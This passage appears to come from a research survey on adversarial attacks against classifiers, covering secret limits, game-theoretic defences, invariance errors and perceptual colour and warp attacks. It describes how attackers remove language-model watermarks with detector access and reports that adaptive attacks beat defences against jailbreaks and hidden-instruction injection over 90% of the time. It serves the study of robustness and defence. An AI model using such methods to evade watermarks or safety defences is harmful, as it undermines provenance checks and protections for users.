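Against one robust model trained on small photographs in 100 categories, the method had an average success rate of 99.8% with an SSIM of 0.944. A competing attack designed for visual similarity had a success rate of 79.1% and an SSIM of 0.832.

A penalty discourages visible change but does not guarantee that the result meets a limit. Suppose the limit requires an SSIM of at least 0.85. Picture A has an SSIM of 0.90 and leaves the correct answer with a probability of 0.10, for a total of 0.23. Picture B has an SSIM of 0.80 and leaves the correct answer with a probability of 0.02, for a total of 0.226. The method would choose B because its total is lower, even though B breaks the limit.

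Optimisation methods commonly raise the weight of a penalty when the result breaks the constraint and lower it when the result is within the constraint. Here, B exceeds the allowed value of 1 − SSIM by 0.05. If the rule adds five times the excess to the weight, the weight rises from 1.0 to 1.25. The totals become 0.255 for A and 0.276 for B, so the method now chooses A. With several limits, each has its own weight, and the search shifts towards meeting whichever limits the current result breaks. The weights in *DASH* stay fixed. The attacker has to know the limits because the size of each adjustment depends on how far the result is from them.

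### What a secret limit is worth

An example with invented success rates can show how much an attacker gains from knowing the limit. Suppose a test rejects every change larger than the limit, which is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8. Changes of those sizes that pass the test succeed at rates of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95, respectively. An attacker who knows these odds but not the limit, and who cannot check the classifier's answers, has to choose one size for every picture.

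| Attacker's choice | Limit is 2 | Limit is 4 | Limit is 8 | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always change by 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Always change by 4 | 0% | 70% | 70% | 47% |
| Always change by 8 | 0% | 0% | 95% | 32% |
| Match the known limit | 40% | 70% | 95% | 68% |

An attacker who doesn't know the limit does best with changes of 4, which succeed 47% of the time. An attacker who knows it succeeds 68% of the time, so keeping the limit secret lowers the attacker's success rate by about 22 percentage points.

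However, a defender who openly sets the limit at 2 does better still, holding the attacker to a 40% success rate. Secrecy is useful only if the strict limit has too great a drawback, usually false alarms. Suppose a detector's score rises with the size of the change, and a threshold that stops changes above 2 also rejects 12% of unaltered pictures. The thresholds for 4 and 8 reject 3% and 0.5%. If the defender picks one of the three at random for each picture, the average false alarm rate is about 5.2%. Some defenders would accept seven more successful attacks in every hundred to avoid rejecting 12% of honest users' pictures.

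Keeping the limit secret protects against far fewer attackers than the table suggests. An attacker with full access to the classifier can find and submit the smallest successful change for each picture, which passes if any successful change would. This attacker therefore averages 68% without knowing the limit. Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort what attackers may know into information about the model, the data, the training and the defence, and they likewise found that information about the model has a disproportionate effect on success.

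### Repeated attempts

If the limit is secret but never changes, knowing it in advance helps an attacker for only a couple of pictures. The attacker in the table can try a change of 8 and, if the test rejects it, a change of 4. The attacker learns the limit from the responses and can use it on every later picture.

A defender can prevent this by choosing a new random limit for each picture, but an attacker who needs only one success can keep trying with new pictures. If each attempt has a chance s of success, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. The table compares an attacker who always changes pictures by 4 with one who learns each limit in advance.

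| Attempts | Without knowing the limits | Knowing the limits | Gain from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 68% | 22 points |
| 2 | 72% | 90% | 18 points |
| 3 | 85% | 97% | 12 points |
| 5 | 96% | 99.7% | 4 points |

A stricter limit doesn't solve this problem either. Against a known limit of 2, an attacker who makes five attempts succeeds at least once 92% of the time. A defender whose limit is known gains more by restricting attempts, for example by blocking an account after its first rejected picture.

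Attackers may not need a new image for each attempt. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who repeatedly submit the same altered input to a defence that makes random choices. If the classifier is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time will answer correctly 20 times in a row only 36% of the time. In the paper's experiments with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, drawing new noise for each submission was always less robust to repetition than reusing the same noise.

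Lucas and colleagues conclude that defences should avoid randomness where possible, but one of their results supports a limited use of it against an attacker who gets a single attempt. They tested a filter that adds noise to an image and then removes it, along with any adversarial changes. Under a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model and its defence, accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when the filter alternated between two patterns, and 88% with fresh noise.

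Repeating an input also reveals that a defence is random. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes a simulated attacker who submits each trial input several times and discards those that receive inconsistent answers. This attacker's rate of effective attacks was 16.7% higher than that of an attacker who trusted every answer.

### Announcing the odds

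A defender can tell attackers everything except the result of the random draw. Game theorists study this in commitment games, also called Stackelberg games, where the defender announces a strategy and the attacker responds. In the example above, the defender can do better than equal odds by using a limit of 2 for 43% of pictures, 4 for 15% and 8 for 42%. A change of 2 then always passes and succeeds 40% of the time. A change of 4 passes 57% of the time and succeeds in 70% of those cases, while a change of 8 passes 42% of the time and succeeds in 95% of those cases, so each of these also succeeds 40% of the time overall.

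These odds hold the attacker to the same 40% success rate as a fixed limit of 2, but the average false alarm rate is about 5.8% instead of 12%. The attacker gains nothing from learning the odds, because every size of change works equally well. An attacker who can find the smallest successful change for each picture still succeeds 68% of the time. Only a stricter limit or a more robust classifier helps against that attacker.

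Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, reached a similar result in a more general model. Their defender observes features of a user's behaviour, such as how often certain words appear in an email, and decides whether the user is an attacker. An attacker gets a reward that depends on the behaviour they choose and receives a fixed penalty if the defender detects them. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also incurs a loss from false alarms.

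At equilibrium in this model, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender has to randomise, but only needs to choose among thresholds on the attacker's reward. The probability of each threshold depends mainly on how much the reward rises at that point. The attacker imitates ordinary users, but only in the kinds of behaviour that bring the highest rewards. A limit on the size of a change is therefore a good threshold only if larger changes are worth more to the attacker. This is true in the invented example, but an attacker may also find a small change that brings a large reward.

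In this model, the defender and the attacker choose at the same time, so it is not a commitment game. But Dritsoula and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a player loses nothing by announcing the odds of a random strategy as long as the draws stay secret, so a defender in their model could commit first and publish the odds. They also describe an earlier model by Lisý and colleagues, very close to the example above, in which each side picks a number between 0 and 1 and the defender detects the attacker if the attacker's number is higher.

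### A public test backed by a private one

A defender can hide a second test instead of hiding a threshold. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, tried this with watermarks in text written by language models. The watermark is a slight statistical pattern in word choice, and the pattern depends on a secret key. A detector with the key measures the pattern's strength. Companies usually keep their detectors private because an attacker could use one to guide edits until the watermark disappears.

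Milis and colleagues first measured how much access to a detector helps an attacker remove a watermark. When the attacker could replace 10% of the words in a text with one kind of two-key watermark, removal succeeded 6.7% of the time without a detector, 8.4% with one that gave only yes-or-no answers, and 97.8% with one that scored every word or part of a word. The yes-or-no answers mainly helped attackers know when to stop, so they damaged the text slightly less. When attackers had another language model rephrase the whole text, success rose from 82% without a detector to 99.5% with full scores. This gain was smaller because rephrasing already worked well without a detector.

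The proposed defence uses two keys, each governing about half the words, and the provider publishes only one. The public detector looks for the published key's pattern. The provider privately checks whether the two patterns together still show a watermark, and then whether the public pattern is suspiciously weaker than the private one. An attacker who stops as soon as the public detector finds nothing usually leaves enough of the private pattern for the combined check to find the watermark. One who keeps erasing the public pattern creates the imbalance that the second check looks for. The attacker therefore has to weaken the watermark enough to evade the first check without creating an imbalance that triggers the second, and can't see the result of either.

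To measure how well attackers could do this, the researchers had them move the p-value past the public threshold by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. The p-value is the probability that a text without a watermark would score at least as high. The attackers could replace up to 20% of the words.

| Attack by replacing words | Passes the combined check | Passes both private checks |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 26.9% | 25.6% |
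| Public detector, factor of 10 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Public detector, factor of 100 | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Public detector, factor of 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.6% |

Attackers did worse with a factor of 10 or 1,000 than if they had ignored the public detector, but with a factor of 100 they did about 5 points better and changed the text only half as much. A real attacker cannot see which factor works, but under Kerckhoffs's principle we should assume they know the method, and they could find a good factor by building a copy with their own keys. The defender should therefore plan for 30.7%.

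The private key did not stop attackers who rephrased the whole text. They succeeded 80.7% of the time without a detector and 98.7% with the largest factor, with almost the same damage to the text. Forging a watermark almost never works without a detector, but when a fully transparent detector was public, attackers who replaced words passed both private checks up to 44.7% of the time. Milis and colleagues describe the risk of a public detector as real but bounded. That seems fair for removal by replacing words, where the private key makes a careless attack worse than an uninformed one, but it is less reassuring for forgery.

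### A secret inside the detector

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of altered images with a built-in secret. The detector rescales every pixel value to a whole number, then rounds it up or down to a neighbouring prime according to a secret list of bits. With values from 0 to 100, for example, 38 becomes 37 or 41. The detector then compares the image's position among reference images in two versions of the data, one made of the rounded values and the other of features from a neural network. Adversarial changes tend to affect the two versions differently.

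The detector classified images as altered or unaltered with more than 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 standard attacks, and with 85.7% accuracy for blurring. When attackers knew the design but not the secret bits, detection fell to 84–90%. The error rate therefore rose to 10–16%, from about 2–5% for most standard attacks.

A list of bits is a better secret than a single threshold because it is far too long to find by trying every possibility. But the results don't show how much of the protection comes from keeping the list secret. In both adaptive attacks that Kaul and colleagues describe, the attacker lacks the bits. Separating the effect of secrecy from that of the design would require a comparison with an attacker who has them. It also matters whether an attacker could learn the bits gradually from the detector's answers, since Carlini and colleagues require that queries reveal nothing about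 a secret.

Tests by a defence's own designers have been poor predictors of what determined attackers can do. The most extensive recent evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team re-tested 12 defences meant to stop language models from giving harmful answers or obeying an attacker's hidden instructions. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated searches and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

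These defences do not set a maximum distance from an original text, so the result provides little evidence about how much knowing ε helps an attacker. The attackers also used far more computing power than many of the original tests, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from knowing the defence and how much came from the extra computing power. A defender who publishes a limit has to expect attackers to use that knowledge and to spend more computing power than the defender's own tests did.

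## Changes within the limit that alter the correct answer

An attacker can learn from a published limit which changes the defender has trained the classifier to ignore. Most of those changes are harmless, but some alter the correct answer, such as strokes that turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that ignores them gets the answer wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a defence built on a distance limit cannot rule out both this error and the more familiar one, in which the classifier changes its answer when it should not.

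### Too sensitive or too invariant

In their definitions, the label oracle O stands for human judges, who can also answer "none of these", for instance when the input is random noise. The attacker starts with a picture x that the classifier f labels correctly and alters it within the limit ε to produce x'.

If f(x') ≠ f(x), then x' is a *sensitivity adversarial example*. This is the usual kind. In an *invariance adversarial example*, the classifier keeps its answer although the correct one has changed to a different class:

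f(x') = f(x), O(x') ≠ O(x), and ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε.

An answer of "none of these" does not count as a different class. Without the limit, the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of an 8 with any other digit that the classifier misreads as an 8.

The smallest change that gives a picture a new class has the size

ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that O(x + δ) is a class other than the original one.

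Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, so for that picture ε*(x) is at most 20 in the ℓ0 norm. One successful alteration gives only an upper bound on ε*(x), because finding the true minimum would require showing people every possible alteration, which nobody can do.

The same five researchers had published a first version of the argument a year earlier, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). They describe a simple classifier with this problem, which rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1) before reading a digit. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, nearly all pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so changes of less than about 0.5 rarely affect the result, and the classifier looks very robust in the ℓ∞ norm. But an attacker can take a white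 1 on a black background and add the missing strokes of a 4 in a grey of 0.49. The rounding erases the grey strokes, so the classifier still reads a 1 where a person sees a 4.

### Why no single limit prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. The ℓp norms are far from aligned, which makes it impossible to choose a good limit.

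Suppose that changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and that no smaller change alters its class. Moving the 3 sideways by one pixel changes, say, 60 pixels and leaves it a 3. If the defender trains the classifier to withstand changes to 15 pixels, that training doesn't ensure that it reads the shifted 3 correctly, though it may still do so, perhaps because it saw shifted digits in training. Raising the limit to 60 covers the shifted 3, but also the 5, which the classifier now has to call a 3. Any limit large enough to include the harmless shift also includes the change of class.

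The same thing happens with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm is imperceptible when added to the original photograph. A classifier that gives the same label after every change of that size has to call the pineapple a goldfinch. The researchers expect this problem in any image collection with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

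Even a well-chosen limit would suit some pictures better than others. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so ε*(x) varies from picture to picture.

### An aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that fixing this problem by replacing the ℓp norm with an aligned distance is no easier than the original task of classifying every picture correctly.

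Suppose someone gives us an aligned distance for handwritten digits. We store ten labelled pictures, one of each digit. When a new picture arrives, we measure its distance to all ten and copy the label of the nearest. If the new picture is a 7, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the stored 7 than to any other stored digit, however untidy the handwriting. The answer is therefore always right, and the distance plus ten pictures make a perfect classifier. (This method is called nearest-neighbour classification. It normally needs many stored examples because ordinary distances are not aligned.)

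The converse also holds. Given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned, so anyone who can build a perfect classifier can also find an aligned distance, and vice versa.

A defender who could build the distance would therefore not need a robust classifier. However, the lemma only concerns a distance that is right for every possible picture. A defender could still benefit from one that is wrong less often than the ℓ2 norm, and the lemma does not rule that out. The 0-or-1 distance also shows that alignment has little to do with whether a person would notice a change, since two completely different pictures of a 7 are at distance 0.

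### The experiment with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to test whether real defences make this error, so they needed digits that had changed class within the limits used in robustness research. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand large changes.

The automated attack takes a test picture, such as an 8, and searches the training pictures of other digits for the closest match. It may rotate each candidate by up to 20 degrees, move it by up to 6 pixels, slant it or resize it, since none of this should change which digit it is. If the best match is a 3, the program groups the pixels that differ substantially between the two pictures into clusters. It then copies different combinations of clusters onto the 8 and uses an image generator to pick the result that looks most like a real digit. Often one cluster is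 enough, such as the pixels where a stroke closes the left side of the 8. Successful examples changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. For the ℓ∞ norm, the program moves the value of every pixel in the original towards its value in the matching picture, as far as the limit allows.

The researchers automatically generated 100 examples for the ℓ0 norm and 100 for each of two ℓ∞ limits, 0.3 and 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One researcher also altered 50 test pictures by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original.

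| Pictures | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% figure is probably a little high. According to the paper's text, people gave 55 of the 100 ℓ0 pictures a new label, kept the old label for 34 and reached no consensus on 18, a total of 107. In the earlier version, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 in the text, which brings the total to 100, but 55% in the table. The higher figure may include every picture whose most common label changed, without applying the 70% rule. Either way, people saw a different digit in about half the pictures.

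The next table shows how often three classifiers agreed with people on the pictures that had changed class. All three labelled 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

| Classifier | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

Binary-ABS had a reported accuracy of 60% under ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 0.4. That score treats the original label as correct for every altered picture, so the classifier scores higher when it misses a change in a picture's true class.

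These percentages come from small numbers of pictures. At a limit of 0.3, only about 20 had changed class, so the undefended classifier's 33% is about seven pictures. In the 2019 version, an undefended classifier agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 pictures and none of the ℓ∞ pictures, which was no better than some of the defended ones. A further test in 2020 gives better evidence that the defence causes the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of classifiers with ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the training limit rose. A classifier trained with a limit of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 and above, although its training had not included changes that large.

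They also tested a certified classifier, whose designers had proved that it would keep the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples with that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 60% (63% in another passage of the same paper). On the examples made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten digits.

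The proof is correct. People had given new labels to 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, leaving 63% and 12% with their original labels, so the classifier seems to have failed on almost exactly the pictures whose class had changed. The certificate even helps the attacker, because it guarantees that the classifier's output will stay the same within the limit. Someone attacking an ordinary classifier has to work out how it will respond, but here the attacker only has to make people see another digit, which one person with an image editor managed in most cases.

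### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

A classifier that ignores real changes of class can still do well on ordinary test pictures, because those pictures vary less than handwriting in general. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the collection contains hardly any borderline cases between a 3 and a 5. A classifier can therefore give the same label to everything within a large distance of each training picture without mislabelling any other training picture.

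Tidying a dataset also creates misleading clues. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as an example. This number is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though presumably a poor one for digits elsewhere, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 does not alter it much.

A simple model shows how a change within the limit can alter the correct answer. Every input has two important values. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign determines the correct answer. The second is +1 or −1 and, in the cleaned data, has the same sign as the first 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second value is right on 99% of tests, and no ℓ∞ change below 1 can flip its answer. But a change slightly greater than ½ can flip the sign of the first value, and so change the correct answer. Robustness training with a limit of 0.99 would favour this classifier over one that uses the first value.

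A defender who knows that a feature should not matter can remove the misleading clue by varying that feature in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits during training. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than a classifier with no defence.

### Are digits a special case?

Tramèr and colleagues concede in a footnote that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, and the limits they tested are far larger than those usually used for photographs. A limit of 0.4 is 102 brightness steps out of 255, nearly 13 times the usual 8. A critic can reasonably argue that 8 steps will seldom turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat, and that the conflict between the two errors therefore has little practical importance for photographs.

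A theoretical result gives this reply some support. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the boundary between two classes after robust training with the boundary that would be best without an attacker. It shows that the gap between them grows at most in proportion to ε or to √ε, depending on how smooth the ideal boundary is. Cutting the limit to a quarter therefore cuts the largest possible gap to a quarter or a half. The result holds for classifiers that can take any shape, which real networks cannot, and it gives no figure for any particular image dataset.

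Tramèr and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that the conflict also exists in photographs but was hidden because nobody could yet train classifiers robust enough to reveal it. They also cited an earlier finding that a change of 16/255 can make a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test so far. The team trained a classifier for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 that was more robust than any before it. They attacked all 10,000 test pictures with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the usual limit of 8/255. The classifier kept the right label for 73.71% of the pictures and failed on the other 2,629. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions of these 2,629 pictures and later the originals.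 The language model GPT-4 also labelled the altered versions.

The three people correctly labelled 64% of the altered pictures they saw. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures in the attacked collection correctly, their accuracy on the whole collection would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately estimated that robustness also levels off near 90% as networks and training data grow. They conclude that perfect robustness on this test is impossible, because about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fit their labels.

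That conclusion overstates the attack's effect. The raters' accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, which means that they also misread roughly 11% to 15% of the originals, depending on whether the 25% is a difference in percentage points. Those 300 to 400 pictures were hard before the attack and account for 3 or 4 of the missing 10 points. The attack seems to have lowered human accuracy by about 6 points. Even this number is uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the team that built the classifier.

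Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered picture as valid if two of the four raters (one of them GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 pictures invalid. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the people chose the same wrong class as the classifier. The others no longer showed any clear object, so the oracle's answer would be "none of these".

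Only the 280 or so deceptive pictures meet the condition for a change of class, which suggests that ε*(x) is at most 8/255 for nearly 3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The classifier's prediction changed on these pictures when people's answers did, so they are not invariance adversarial examples for it. The standard test still counts each one as a failure. To get a perfect score, a classifier would have to keep the original labels on these pictures, which is the error that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

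The critic is therefore right that changes within the usual limit seldom alter the correct class, at least for CIFAR-10. But they do alter it in a few per cent of cases, which is significant for a test on which researchers compete over gains of one or two points.

### Larger pictures and newer classifiers

Whether the same happens in larger photographs depends on the limit and on the classifier the attacker uses to design the change. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and showed each to people for a fifth of a second. With an ℓ2 limit of 30, changes designed on an adversarially trained network made people choose a different category about 90% of the time. Changes of the same size designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the researchers aimed for a particular category,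 people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

An ℓ2 norm of 30 is about two and a half times what an attacker could reach by changing every value by 8 steps, and ten times the limit used to train the network. The study shows that modest changes can alter what people see in a large photograph, but not that the usual limits allow such changes. It also suggests that the problem was slow to appear because changes that fool an ordinary network mostly look like noise, while those that fool a robust one more often have to resemble the new class.

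Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, gives two examples within 8/255, from a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. He showed the altered pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible answers, and most people took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. This evidence is anecdotal, and a short list makes agreement more likely. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked the same kind of defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. In a corrected version, they found that some changes within 8/255 had a recognisable meaning, while others did not seem to.

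Robust image classifiers are still a long way from sharing people's idea of a class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and searched for images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions, whereas natural pictures of one class varied in about 20. Even the most robust networks accepted vast numbers of images that no person would call a cat. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. The figures from Bartoldson and colleagues support this for most of their pictures, since 1,902 of the 2,629 failures still showed the original class well enough to count as valid.

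Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier labeled a picture a lion and the other labeled it a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agreed with the person on each choice. The result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

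A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures did not have to stay within a set distance of an original, so they are not invariance adversarial examples. But they show that training with a limit of 4/255, which was used for the four original classifiers, leaves the boundaries between classes well away from where people draw them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes also affects how classifiers handle large changes that leave their answers the same.

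Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures from testing. This raises their classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. The comparison with people becomes fairer, but the list of invalid pictures comes from attacks on one classifier. An attack on a better classifier would change the pictures differently, and someone would have to check those pictures too.

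## Unnoticed changes that exceed the limit

The unnoticed one-pixel shift described earlier can change some values by the whole brightness range. If a picture shows a black door next to a white wall, the shift can turn white pixels along the door's edge black, which changes their values by 255 steps, about 32 times a limit of 8. If the edge runs the full height of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 672 values change by the whole range. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, this gives an ℓ2 norm of about 26, about twice the norm from changing every value in the picture by 8 steps.

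An ℓp norm measures the difference between pixels in the same position, so moving an object counts as erasing it in one place and drawing it in another. An attacker can exploit this by searching over angles, displacements or colours instead of separate pixel values. Each kind of change needs its own limit, in degrees, pixels or units of colour, because a large enough change becomes obvious or even alters the correct answer, as when a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9.

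### Rotations, shifts and warps

Small rotations and shifts have so few settings that an attacker can try them all. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) tested this attack on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The attack reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 95.7% to 5.9%.

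The larger of these changes are easy to see. A photograph rotated by 30 degrees looks tilted, and Tramèr and Boneh note that the rotation leaves black areas that a program can easily detect. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, these larger changes preserve the content but are not indistinguishable from the original.

A smooth warp is harder to spot because each part of the picture moves by a slightly different amount. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a warping attack called Elastic, which modifies an earlier attack, StAdv. The attacker assigns an arrow to every pixel, and the pixel takes the value at the arrow's tip in the original picture. If the tip falls between pixels, the program blends the nearest values. It also smooths the arrows, so that neighbouring pixels move together and lines bend without breaking. The blended values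 change gradually as the arrows move, so the attacker can follow the gradient of the loss, as in projected gradient descent. The limit applies to the arrows before smoothing.

Even a tiny warp can break an ℓ∞ limit. Suppose a black pixel next to a white area takes its value from a point 0.4 pixels to the right. The new value is 60% black and 40% white, a change of 102 steps. To stay within a limit of 8, the arrow could be only about 0.03 pixels long. (The Shadow Attack, which targets certified classifiers, also relies on smooth changes that are large in ℓp norms.)

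### Changes of colour

Computers store colours as amounts of red, green and blue, but equal steps in these amounts do not look equal to people. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) illustrate this in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* by adding the same random noise, of up to 15 steps, to either the green or the blue values of a bright green square. The noise is visible in the green values but not in the blue, although its ℓp norm is the same in both cases for every p.

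Their attack replaces the ℓp norm with CIEDE2000, a measure of colour difference from the International Commission on Illumination. For one pixel, in its usual form, the distance is

ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + ΔR ].

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, chroma (how vivid the colour is) and hue. The weights S_L, S_C and S_H come from large studies of how people judge colours, and vary with the colours being compared. ΔR corrects for the way chroma and hue interact. Without that correction, a chroma difference of 6 with a weight of 3 adds as much to the distance as a lightness difference of 2 with a weight of 1. Zhao and colleagues measure the change to a whole picture with the ℓ2 norm of its pixels' distances.

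The more efficient of their two attacks, PerC-AL, starts from the original picture and repeats the following procedure up to 1,000 times:

1. If the classifier does not yet give the answer the attacker wants, change the picture slightly in the direction that makes this answer more likely.
2. If the classifier does give that answer, change the picture slightly in the direction that reduces the colour distance from the original.
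3. Bring all values back into the permitted range and round them to whole brightness steps.

Reducing the colour distance eventually brings back another answer, so the program has to push the picture across the boundary between the two answers again. The picture crosses this boundary many times, in ever smaller steps, and the program keeps the successful version with the smallest colour distance. The calculation doesn't use ε or project the picture onto a limit.

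Zhao, Liu and Larson compared PerC-AL with two attacks that use ℓp norms. I-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign method under a gradually increasing ℓ∞ limit, and DDN searches for the smallest ℓ2 norm. The researchers used 1,000 photographs from the 2017 NIPS contest and chose a wrong answer for each in advance. All three attacks succeeded on every photograph. The table gives the average sizes of the changes, with ℓ∞ in brightness steps and ℓ2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

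| Attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1.59 | 2.51 | 318 |
| DDN | 7.62 | 0.82 | 112 |
| PerC-AL | 17.04 | 1.13 | 57 |

PerC-AL halved the colour distance compared with DDN, but its largest changes were more than twice as big, averaging 17 steps. That exceeds both customary ℓ∞ limits, 8 and 16. The ℓ2 norm, however, remained small. Changing every value in these pictures by a single step would give an ℓ2 norm of about 2, so a typical ℓ2 limit would probably have covered these changes.

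I-FGSM fooled this classifier with changes of less than 2 steps, so an attacker does not need to exceed a limit to do so. Larger changes become useful when the attacker wants the wrong answer's score to exceed the correct one's by a wide margin. Zhao and colleagues required this in a separate test, where any wrong answer would do. PerC-AL achieved it with a colour distance of 115, compared with 238 for DDN, and its pictures withstood JPEG compression better. Larger changes should also help against a classifier trained to resist changes of 8 steps, but the researchers left that test to future work.

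They did not test whether people could see the changes either. They base their claim of imperceptibility on sample pictures and a formula that evaluates each pixel separately, although Sen and colleagues found that the same change is easier to notice around a cat's eyes than when scattered. The attack works poorly on smooth, dull areas such as a grey sky. A modified version allows larger changes where neighbouring pixels already vary, which moves some of the perturbation into textured areas.

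In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) apply similar ideas to a patch, a small area where the attacker may change pixels by any amount. Their program looks for a place that strongly influences the classifier and has enough texture to hide the changes. It then adjusts brightness and saturation in a way meant to keep each pixel's base colour. For example, changing a pixel from (200, 100, 50) to (220, 110, 55) makes it brighter but keeps the proportions of red, green and blue.

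### Changes to deep features

A neural network converts a picture into many internal values, called activations, that depend on shapes, textures and other patterns. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, by Xu, Tao and Zhang, limits how far an attack may move these activations but sets no limit on pixel values.

One fixed limit for all activations would work badly, because a change of 1 may be large for one activation and trivial for another. Xu and colleagues therefore record how each activation varies across the training pictures and limit the change in its percentile. If an activation is at the median and the limit is 10 percentage points, it may move between the 40th and 60th percentiles. A penalty that rises as the activation nears either end of this range discourages larger changes. The resulting changes largely follow shapes and textures already in the picture.

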